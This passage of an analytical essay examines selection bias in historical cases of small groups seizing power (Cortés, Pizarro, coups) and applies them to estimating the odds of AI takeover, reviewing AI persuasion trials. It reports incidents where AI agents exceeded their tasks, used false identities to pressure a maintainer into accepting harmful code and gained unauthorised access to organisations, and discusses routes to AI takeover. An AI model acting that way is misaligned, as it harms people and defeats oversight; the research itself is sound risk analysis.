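The cluster also can't show which shared feature mattered, because ocean-going ships, steel, experience of earlier conquests and, in the Americas, new diseases all arrived with the same people at about the same time. The cases aren't independent either. Kokotajlo thinks Pizarro learned from Cortés, whose strategy was similar.

He also pointed out that he had not known about Albuquerque when he started writing. He had predicted from the other two cases that there would be a third, and he found one after about 20 minutes of searching. This was a real prediction, but an easy one to fulfil, because anyone who searches for a success will find one if it exists, however many other expeditions failed. A harder test would be to take the first ten Iberian expeditions after 1519, whatever they achieved, and look up how each ended.

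Finally, Kokotajlo denied that the conquistadors had "many failed attempts and a few successes". This is the most important part of his reply because it concerns the denominator of the success rate. Four months later, an audience member asked him about failures, and Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He added that the same thing had very nearly happened to both Cortés and Pizarro. If only those two count as successes, his guess implies a success rate of 14% to 25%.

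Lucky escapes in a winner's biography help us estimate how many others failed. If an expedition had to survive four crises, with an even chance of surviving each, only one in 16 would succeed. The other 15 commanders, though equally able, would have died or turned back, and few people would know their names.

### Expeditions that collapsed

General histories of the Spanish conquest describe many failures. The following seven are among the larger ones, with approximate numbers of Europeans.

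| Expedition | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Juan Ponce de León, Florida, 1521 | 200 | Calusa warriors drove the settlers away, and Ponce died of his wound |
| Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, Atlantic coast of North America, 1526 | 600 | The settlement collapsed within months, and about 150 people survived |
| Francisco de Montejo, Yucatán, 1527–35 | 400 | Montejo gave up after two attempts |
| Pánfilo de Narváez, Florida, 1528 | 300 marched inland | Four survivors reached Mexico eight years later |
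| Diego de Almagro, Chile, 1535–37 | 500 | Almagro returned to Peru without a conquest |
| Hernando de Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | 600 | De Soto and about half his men died |
| Francisco Vázquez de Coronado, south-western North America, 1540–42 | 350 | Coronado found no riches and turned back |

This list can't be used to calculate a success rate because it includes only failures, not successes such as the conquest of the Muisca in what is now Colombia. But it is enough to refute the claim that there were few failed attempts.

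Albuquerque also failed at times. Kokotajlo argued that the Portuguese had only one Indian Ocean to conquer, so they had no chance to fail elsewhere. That is true if each case is a whole ocean, but the outcomes vary if each case is a port. Albuquerque took Malacca in 1511, but he had to take Goa twice, and his attacks on Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513 failed. He did not secure Hormuz until 1515, so the plan that Kokotajlo describes as complete by 1513 was still unfinished that year.

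Kokotajlo could answer the list of American failures by excluding Florida. He noted that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas, so an expedition to Florida had no comparable empire to conquer. The possibility principle would let him leave Florida out because the outcome was impossible there. That is fair for a claim about what happens when a small force attacks an empire, but it leaves only two American cases. The expedition is the better unit for the argument about AI, because someone who asks how far skill will carry a newcomer can't assume that the newcomer will find a target as vulnerable as Mexico in 1519. Narváez and de Soto both hoped to find another Mexico or Peru. Montejo's son conquered much of Yucatán in the 1540s, so success was possible there and Yucatán stays in the sample either way.

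### Did the failures have the same skills?

Kokotajlo makes a claim about cause as well as possibility, attributing the conquests partly to technology and partly to strategic and diplomatic cunning. The Spaniards knew which promises they could break and how to persuade local people to join them, and he thinks they learned this from earlier conquests. He calls this his "non-expert guess". To support it, he imagines Cortés giving his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving, and doubts that they would have conquered Mexico.

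The failed expeditions are a better test than an imagined one because several of their leaders had the experience he describes. De Soto had ridden ahead to speak to the Inca emperor Atahualpa the day before Pizarro seized Atahualpa. He tried the same method in North America, taking one local chief after another hostage, but gained no empire. Almagro had been Pizarro's partner. Montejo had sailed with Cortés and was sent by him to Spain to plead Cortés's case at court. Cortés himself led a disastrous march to Honduras in the 1520s and founded a colony in Baja California that failed in the 1530s.

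So this kind of skill was not sufficient for success, though the comparison doesn't rule out that it raised the chance. Narváez was probably a poor diplomat, since Cortés defeated him in 1520 and then recruited most of his men.

These failures also suggest that Cortés and Pizarro succeeded partly because each captured a ruler whom a whole empire was used to obeying. De Soto met many separate chiefs, and the Maya of Yucatán lived in more than a dozen independent provinces, so capturing one chief gave the Spaniards only one town. This explanation still needs testing on other cases, but someone who read only a biography of Cortés would be unlikely to think of it.

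Kokotajlo also says that if he is wrong and the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, since a small force would have won without one. That follows only if no other advantage explains the victory. If Cortés won because of steel, disease or a captured emperor, an AI system would need an advantage with a similar effect, and being as clever as Cortés would not be enough.

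### Epidemics and allies

Readers told Kokotajlo that he had underrated disease. He added a caveat that his conclusion held at least in times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books. In his defence, Albuquerque's victories show that Europeans could win important victories without an epidemic. But Albuquerque defeated ports, so his case can't show that Mexico or Peru would have fallen without an epidemic.

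The Mexican case allows a comparison, because Cortés failed to hold the capital, Tenochtitlan, before the smallpox epidemic and conquered it afterwards. He captured the emperor in November 1519, before smallpox had reached central Mexico. The people of the city rose against the Spaniards in the summer of 1520 and drove them out with heavy losses. Smallpox swept through the region that autumn, and Cortés took the city in August 1521. He had also gathered more allies and built a fleet for the lake around the city, and the disease killed his allies too, so the epidemic is not the only possible explanation, but the comparison is still a strong reason to keep the caveat.

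The allies matter even more for the argument about persuasion. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés began the final siege with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. Spaniards made up about 1% or less of the attacking force, and the two sides may have been roughly equal in size. Describing the conquest as 500 men defeating an empire of millions is therefore misleading, and any explanation of it has to cover how Cortés came to have so many allies.

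In his talk Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror presents himself as a more attractive leader than his rivals, and each victory brings more allies for the next fight. This fits the conquest of Mexico well, and it explains how a small advantage can grow into a huge conquest. A commenter on the talk compared this with how the richest people make their fortunes, by staying in charge of an enterprise that can grow to the size of the world economy, which doesn't require being a million times cleverer than everyone else. So the size of the Aztec empire is a poor measure of how skilful Cortés was.

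But Cortés's allies had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Another commenter cited historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* for the point that hostile local peoples looked for partners against each other, and especially against the strongest power nearby. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for decades before Cortés arrived. Persuading people to join a war they already want to fight takes less skill than changing their minds, and their leaders may have been using Cortés as much as he used them. The leaders misjudged what would follow, since the Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled their allies too. Someone arguing about AI could reasonably conclude from Mexico that a newcomer can exploit existing divisions, but not that it can create them by talking.

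A commenter in the same discussion remembered reading that invaders had conquered India in 19 of 21 attempts, "or something like that". That is a success rate of about 90%, but such a list probably leaves out small bands of adventurers who died early in their attempts, which would make the rate too high. Many of the listed invaders also led large armies, so even an accurate count would be weak evidence of how often small forces succeed.

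### How a few soldiers take a state

Coups are probably a better source of evidence than conquests, because researchers have counted them. Forethought's report notes that there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but does not give the number of attempts. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, whose data set is among that report's references, counted 457 attempts, of which 227, or about half, succeeded.

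The rate depends on Powell and Thyne's definitions. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a much lower bar than a year. Plotters also usually wait until they think they will win, so the figure describes attempts that insiders judged worth the risk. It excludes plots that were never launched, which may well outnumber those that were.

Forethought also cites examples to show that a small part of the army can be enough. It lists 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten who carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. The Gabonese coup is a poor example because French troops restored M'Ba within two days, so it failed by the seven-day rule. It also took place in February 1964, not in 1963 as Forethought says.

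The number of soldiers can also understate the support a leader had. Jerry Rawlings, who led the 1981 coup in Ghana, had tried and failed to seize power in May 1979. His statements at his trial made him popular, and in June soldiers freed him and overthrew the government. By 1981 he was a former head of state with a national following. Persuasion seems to have helped him a great deal, but anyone who remembers only the ten soldiers will think he started with almost nothing.

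Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* gives a better account of what persuasion does in a coup. In *46*, an episode of his podcast, Filan (2025) asked Davidson how a minority of an army could defeat the majority. Davidson answered with Singh's theory that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. The plotters seize a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody objects, the announcement becomes believable and then true. A common tactic is to call the top commanders together, tell them that everyone present has already agreed, and count on nobody objecting.

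On this account, the plotters don't have to make anyone like them or share their aims. Davidson told Filan that a tenth of an army might win even if most of the rest preferred the old government, as long as they did not know this about each other. Controlling what people believe about each other is a different skill from winning followers, and the biography of a great orator is evidence mainly about winning followers.

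Singh also avoided selecting on the dependent variable. He studied 471 coup attempts, including failures, and compared several coups in Ghana in detail. He found that coups by the most senior officers succeed more often than those by junior ones. A general can call the other generals to a meeting, so his rank explains part of the success that a reader might otherwise credit to his persuasiveness. This makes the finding harder to apply to an AI system, which has no rank unless somebody gives it one. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI system does have an influential position, as an adviser to the whole military. Officers hack it and have it tell everyone that the coup already has broad support.

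### The failures that Forethought needs

Forethought's central argument begins with the fact that rulers and plotters have always needed other people. This is safe as a claim about a necessary condition but close to trivial, because failed plotters had supporters too. The important claim is that people's refusal to cooperate has been a real check on attempts to seize power. Only failed attempts can show this, so the report would be stronger if it included more of them.

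Some coups have failed after officials or soldiers refused to cooperate. In Berlin in March 1920, officials refused to work for the leaders of a right-wing coup and workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. In Algiers in 1961, conscripts heard President de Gaulle on their radios and refused to follow the rebel generals. In Moscow in 1991, troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup was over in three days. If machines loyal to the coup leaders had replaced the officials, conscripts and troops, these attempts might have ended differently.

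These three cases also show only what is possible, because they fit the argument so well. To learn how much difference AI could make, a researcher would have to count how many of the 230 failed coups in Powell and Thyne's data failed because people refused to obey, rather than because someone betrayed the plot or loyal troops won the fight. Better persuasion or obedient machines would help plotters overcome refusals, but perhaps not the other causes of failure.

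Even that count would miss the most important group, the coups that nobody attempts, because they leave no failures to record. Forethought says that coup attempts are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI removed the need for soldiers to cooperate, its main effect might be to lead people to attempt coups that they don't attempt now.

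### Lists of failures that reassure

Someone who wants to calm these fears can make the same mistake in reverse. Suppose a writer lists 30 eloquent extremists who never came near power and concludes that persuasion can't win control of a state. The list proves that eloquence is not sufficient, but it can't show that success is impossible, or even rare, because the writer chose the 30 for having failed. For the same reason, the rule of three doesn't apply to the list.

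The failures may also have looked just like future winners at the same stage. A list of failed persuaders drawn up in 1928 could have included Hitler, whose coup had failed five years earlier and whose party had just won 2.6% of the vote. Fidel Castro's first attack on the Cuban government failed in 1953, and he took power in 1959. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992 and won the presidency in 1998. These three were chosen because they later took power, so they can't show how often failed persuaders go on to succeed.

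Another reassuring argument is that earlier alarms about new ways to influence people, such as social media, were mostly exaggerated. A fair count would include the alarms that proved justified and the dangers nobody warned about. It would also separate alarms that were wrong from those that led people to take precautions.

An argument from evolution avoids the selection problem. People whom strangers could easily talk into acting against their own interests would have left fewer descendants, so a short conversation should not be expected to have that power. This is plausible, but in some of the historical cases people didn't have to be fooled, quickly or otherwise, because cooperating served their interests. The Tlaxcalans had interests in common with Cortés, and soldiers in a coup usually act in their own interest when they join the side they expect to win.

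The record of established democracies offers firmer reassurance, because it covers countries where coups could have happened and did not. Davidson told Filan that mature democracies have been robust against military coups but less so recently against what he calls executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own power step by step. He cited Venezuela and Hungary. The record therefore looks much more reassuring if a writer counts only military coups than if they count both kinds.

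### What is left of the argument

Restated so that it claims only what the cases support, the argument would run as follows:

1. A few small groups have gained control of large states without being stronger than all their opponents combined. Cortés, Pizarro and the leaders of several coups are examples.
2. They succeeded largely because other people joined them or did not resist. In Mexico many of those people already wanted to fight the ruling power, and in coups many simply expected the plotters to win.
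3. Other conditions helped, including epidemics, civil wars, rulers whom an enemy could capture and senior positions in the army. Leaders with similar skills failed where such conditions were missing.
4. An AI system, or a person using one, would therefore not need an overwhelming advantage in order to gain power. If it were as skilled as these leaders and had comparable resources and opportunities, it might succeed.

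This version still refutes the view that only a godlike AI system could take over. It doesn't show how likely a takeover is, or that skill in persuasion would be the deciding factor. Some coups have failed for lack of cooperation, and Forethought's argument adds the separate possibility that AI could remove the need for it. The 230 failed coups are the first place to look for evidence of how much that would matter.

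## Carrying historical success rates over to AI

The corrected argument's conclusion is only that an AI system might gain power, and people planning for the risk will want to know how likely that is. In the invented population, 2% of all movements gained power, as did about 3.5% of those led by a gifted persuader. Applying either rate to an AI system assumes causal homogeneity, meaning that the causes behind the human record would work the same way for a new kind of actor. Geddes's critics objected when she relied on that assumption to apply a theory about old empires to Latin America, and the differences between Lenin and a computer program are much greater.

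How much an AI case differs from the historical ones depends on who is seeking power. A general or party leader who uses AI to write speeches and talk to voters is still a human leader with a new tool, much like the first politicians to use radio. An AI system that seeks power for itself differs from every leader in the historical count. Researchers should state which of these cases an estimate covers, because some of the obstacles an AI system would face acting alone disappear when a powerful person is using it.

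### Whether the same causes operate

The best reason to carry the rate over to AI is that an AI system would have to win over the same voters, soldiers and officials as a human leader, and take control of the same ministries and armies. Many bids for power failed because of those people or institutions. For example, the Bulgarian army put down the communists in 1923, and it would have been just as loyal if an AI system had written the communists' leaflets.

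There is also some direct evidence that AI systems and people persuade by the same means. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in how far the groups shifted opinion, and the link was about as strong among the humans as among the AI systems. When limited to the message length and writing speed of champion debaters, the AI did no better than debaters the researchers had coached. So in these conversations AI seems to have had the same kind of influence as a well-informed person, but more of it.

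But several differences could make the historical rate too low for AI. *Artificial Influence*, a 2023 analysis of AI-driven persuasion, points out that an AI system doesn't tire, costs little per conversation and can draft many replies before choosing the most persuasive. Many copies of it can also run at once. The professional fundraisers in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Ten thousand copies of an AI system could hold that many in 15 minutes, if enough people were willing to talk.

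Some of these advantages have turned out smaller than they sound. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had a second model pick the best of at least 12 draft replies. This added 2.3 percentage points to the effect of openly available models, but only about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. Giving the system information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. AI's cost advantage is also limited, because a campaign still has to reach people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

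People may also react differently to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. No human leader had this advantage, but it may not extend to questions on which people would risk their lives.

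Other differences could make the historical rate too high for AI. An AI system can't stand for election or hold a commission, and a soldier who obeys it can't claim to be following a lawful order. It also depends on machines that somebody else controls, so an operator can shut it down without having to find it, whereas Lenin hid in Finland in the summer of 1917 from a government that wanted to arrest him. Operators can usually read an AI system's conversations as well, and a conspiracy is unlikely to succeed if its opponents read every message.

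These obstacles are smaller if people help the AI system. A politician can give it legal standing, and an operator who is part of the plot won't shut it down. The historical rate is neither a safe minimum nor a safe maximum, because some large differences between AI systems and past movements raise the chance of success and others lower it. A more careful approach is to sort past failures by cause and ask which causes would change for an AI system.

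### Coding failures by cause

For each failed bid, the researcher records every condition for success that it lacked, not only the event that ended it. A movement that troops dispersed may also have had too few supporters to succeed even if the troops had stayed away. A second person should code the same cases independently, because coding requires judging what would have happened under different conditions.

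Suppose that the 980 failures in the invented population divide as follows.

| What the bid lacked | Failures | Could winning over the public have reversed the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Only a following | 196 | Possibly |
| A following and the cooperation of the army or officials | 392 | Not by itself |
| Only the cooperation of the army or officials | 245 | No |
| Something else, such as protection from a foreign army | 147 | No |

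A perfect persuader of the public could have reversed at most the 196 failures that lacked only a following. Reversing all of them would raise the success rate from 2% (20 in 1,000) to 21.6% (216 in 1,000), but nearly four in five bids would still fail. Some of the 196 would probably have failed for another reason even with a following. If half of them had succeeded, the success rate would be 11.8%.

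The real communist bids of 1917 to 1924 give a rough idea of how the coding might go. Six of the eight relevant bids did not hold power for 100 days. Of those six, only the Bavarian bid both lacked a large following and faced no army able and willing to defend the government in the capital. Troops from outside Bavaria crushed it within weeks. Germany in October 1923 is harder to code. The party had many members, but workers' delegates refused to back a general strike, so whether it had a large following depends on whether the researcher counts members or people who would act. Either way, the party faced a loyal army.

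One objection is that an AI system might persuade officers and officials as well as the public. In the invented example, this could turn another 637 failures into successes, raising the ceiling from 216 to 853 in 1,000. The ceiling therefore depends far more on whom the system can persuade than on how well it persuades the public.

Officers are harder to approach than voters because any of them can report the plot. If each officer has a 10% chance of reporting it, a plotter who approaches 20 of them has an 88% chance of exposure. The ability to hold thousands of conversations is of little use here, since each one adds to the risk. But officers don't decide independently, and if Singh's account of coups is right, winning over a few senior commanders may be enough. Historical counts can't show how well an AI system would win them over. The ceiling also assumes that governments stay as they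 were, but they could use AI to keep their officers loyal.

### What the experiments have found

Researchers can study AI persuasion with randomised trials, an option historians don't have because they can't assign gifted persuaders to movements. In such a trial, researchers randomly choose who talks to the AI system before anyone knows whose views will change, and they include the people who were unmoved in the analysis. They can therefore compare how many people changed their minds with and without the conversation.

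Selection can return if people drop out. In the trials against human experts, between 3.5% and 5% of people matched with a partner left before giving a final answer, and in two of the four studies the dropout rate differed between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results under assumptions unfavourable to the AI, and it still did better than the experts.

Besides the trials of 2025 and those against experts, two more recent trials are relevant to bids for power. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed real petitions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. In the table, "points" are percentage points.

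| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models on 707 issues | 76,977 UK adults | No persuasive conversation | Views moved 9.4 points on average |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | 6,923 people across four studies | Elite debaters and professional canvassers | AI moved views 4.6 points more than debaters and 5.9 more than canvassers |
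| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 14,779 UK adults across two studies | Neutral conversation with an AI | Signing rose by 12.8 points in one study and 19.7 in the other |
| Kalla, everyday use | 3,160 people | Unmodified chatbot | Hidden persuasion moved views 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks, and one open attempt moved them 0.36 |

The trials against experts were a hard test for the AI. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, talked to a partner by text for a median of 14 minutes and then rated it again, without being told whether the partner was human. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. None of the 275 people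 tested as persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

In another trial, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

These results apply to text conversations between strangers. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers, as a real campaigner could, or make use of a voice, a uniform or an old friendship. The comparison is still much fairer than some others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trial in which some people watched a human advocate on video for 30 to 60 seconds and others talked with a chatbot that wrote a median of 614 words. The effects differed clearly, but the messages also differed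 in length, and only the people talking with the chatbot could reply.

Persuasion also seems harder where people already have strong loyalties. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports trials before national elections. Chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, while opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten points. About one in ten Canadian and Polish participants said they would switch their vote, compared with one in 25 Americans. David Rand, a senior author on the research, cautioned that a stated intention is not the same as a vote.

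### From a change of opinion to a movement

A leader making a bid for power needs people who stay loyal for months or years. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. In the follow-up to the expert trials, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Repeated conversations might maintain the effect, but these trials did not test that.

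A movement also needs people to make sacrifices or take risks. Signing a petition is a real political act, and participants had to give their name and email address on a separate website, but it carries little risk. In the same trials, how much a method of persuasion changed opinions did not correlate with how much it changed behaviour. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their views but the least effective way to get them to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which fits how many movements grow, by getting sympathisers to act. The large effects on opinion may therefore be the wrong ones to use in an estimate.

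No participant in these trials had to recruit a neighbour, keep a secret or obey an order, so the trials can't show whether an AI system could build an organisation.

They also paid people to listen. Kalla's trial comes closer to ordinary life. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against each participant's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade. The share of people supporting the policy changed by about one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. The effect may have been small because hidden persuasion is weak or because the subject seldom came up, but either would limit a persuader who has to wait for an opening. If a conversation moves views by 12.9 points and only one person in a hundred agrees to have it, the average view in the population moves by about 0.13 points.

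Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were so persuasive outside experiments, its effects should already be visible, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. The lack of visible effects is reasonable evidence that getting people's attention is difficult. It is weaker evidence about covert persuasion, where a success may leave no record, and nobody has counted the serious attempts.

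The average effect can also understate the risk, because a bid for power may need only a few thousand devoted followers. If one conversation in 10,000 produced such a follower (an invented rate), ten million conversations would produce 1,000. A trial with about 7,000 participants would probably include at most one, and the average change in opinion would look the same whether or not such people existed. To measure this risk, researchers would have to look for extreme reactions in much larger samples.

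### Incident reports and complete counts

Experimenters usually tell an AI system to persuade. Much of the public evidence on whether AI systems try to influence people without being asked comes from incident reports, which exist because somebody noticed something. To learn how common a behaviour is, a researcher needs every run of a test, including those in which nothing happened.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published both kinds of evidence about one test in August 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a cybersecurity exercise in July. They traced it to one run, in which an AI agent had gone beyond its task and targeted real people. In the most serious sequence, the agent used false identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into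 accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, about 8% of runs. Someone who had read only about the original alert would have known of one run and could not have calculated a rate. The full count also shows how much the models differed.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
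|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The number of actions is a poor basis for a rate because most of the 19 belonged to a single line of activity by one agent. The runs were also not fully independent, since later agents found and reused accounts an earlier one had left behind.

Even the complete count has a selection problem. AISI reviewed this exercise because it had set off an alarm, so 8% is the rate in a test chosen partly for its outcome. AISI has begun checking its past tests for similar behaviour, which should give a better idea of the rate across tests. The conditions were also unusual, because the agents had open internet access, AISI had switched off some safety filters, and errors in the instructions led some agents to believe they could not solve the task within its limits. AISI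 warns it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

A much larger review gives a very different figure. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. That is about one in 47,000, but Anthropic was counting a narrower and more serious outcome. The models reached the internet only because of a fault in a test environment that should have been sealed. The outcome was presumably impossible in runs without such a fault, so the possibility principle would exclude them. The relevant denominator is the number of runs in which a model could have reached a real organisation, and the rate among those runs must be higher than one in 47,000.

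Neither count gives the chance that an AI system would try to take power. But they do show that a useful report includes the number of runs, the conditions, the definition of the behaviour and the cases in which it did not occur.

### A template for an estimate

An estimate should include the population, the starting rate, the range, and each adjustment with its reason, so that others can check it. The table lists these for an AI system acting on its own, using the invented numbers.

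| Item | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Control of a national government for at least a year | Excludes brief seizures of a capital |
| Population | Human bids led by gifted persuaders | Closest available match in skill |
| Starting rate | 18 of 508, or 3.5% | Counts failures as well as successes |
| Allowance for lost records | As low as 0.7% | There may have been 4,900 failures, not 980 |
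| Upward adjustment | To 13.2% | Assumes that 20% of the failures lacked only a following and that AI would reverse half of those |
| Downward adjustment | To 3.3% | Assumes that operators would stop three-quarters of attempts early |
| Range | 0.07% to 23% | Combines the least and most favourable assumptions |

Of the 508 movements with gifted persuaders, 18 succeeded and 490 failed. If 20% of the failures, or 98 movements, lacked only a following, counting half of those as successes adds 49 and adjusts the total upward to 67 out of 508. But movements with gifted persuaders probably lacked a following less often than others did, so 20% may be too high, and the adjustment may count the benefit of persuasion twice.

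The low end of the range assumes that there were 4,900 failures, that AI would reverse none of them, and that operators would stop nine attempts in ten. The high end assumes that there were 980 failures, that AI would reverse all 98, and that operators would stop no attempts. The central figure of 3.3% is close to the starting rate only because two guesses cancel out, so it should not be presented without the range.

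If AI could also win over officers and officials, the high end of the range would rise from 23% to about 86%. That change is too large to include in the range, so an author who believes AI could do this should give a separate estimate, with evidence for the assumption. A bid by a person in power who uses AI also needs a separate estimate, because operators might then help and the starting population should be bids by people in similar positions.

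The risk over a period depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate per attempt. At 3.3% per attempt, ten independent attempts would have about a 28% chance of producing at least one success. If AI made attempts easier, there could be more of them, and the total risk could rise even if each were less likely to succeed than a human attempt. But attempts by copies of the same system would not be independent, because the same safeguard might stop them all or the same weakness might let them all through.
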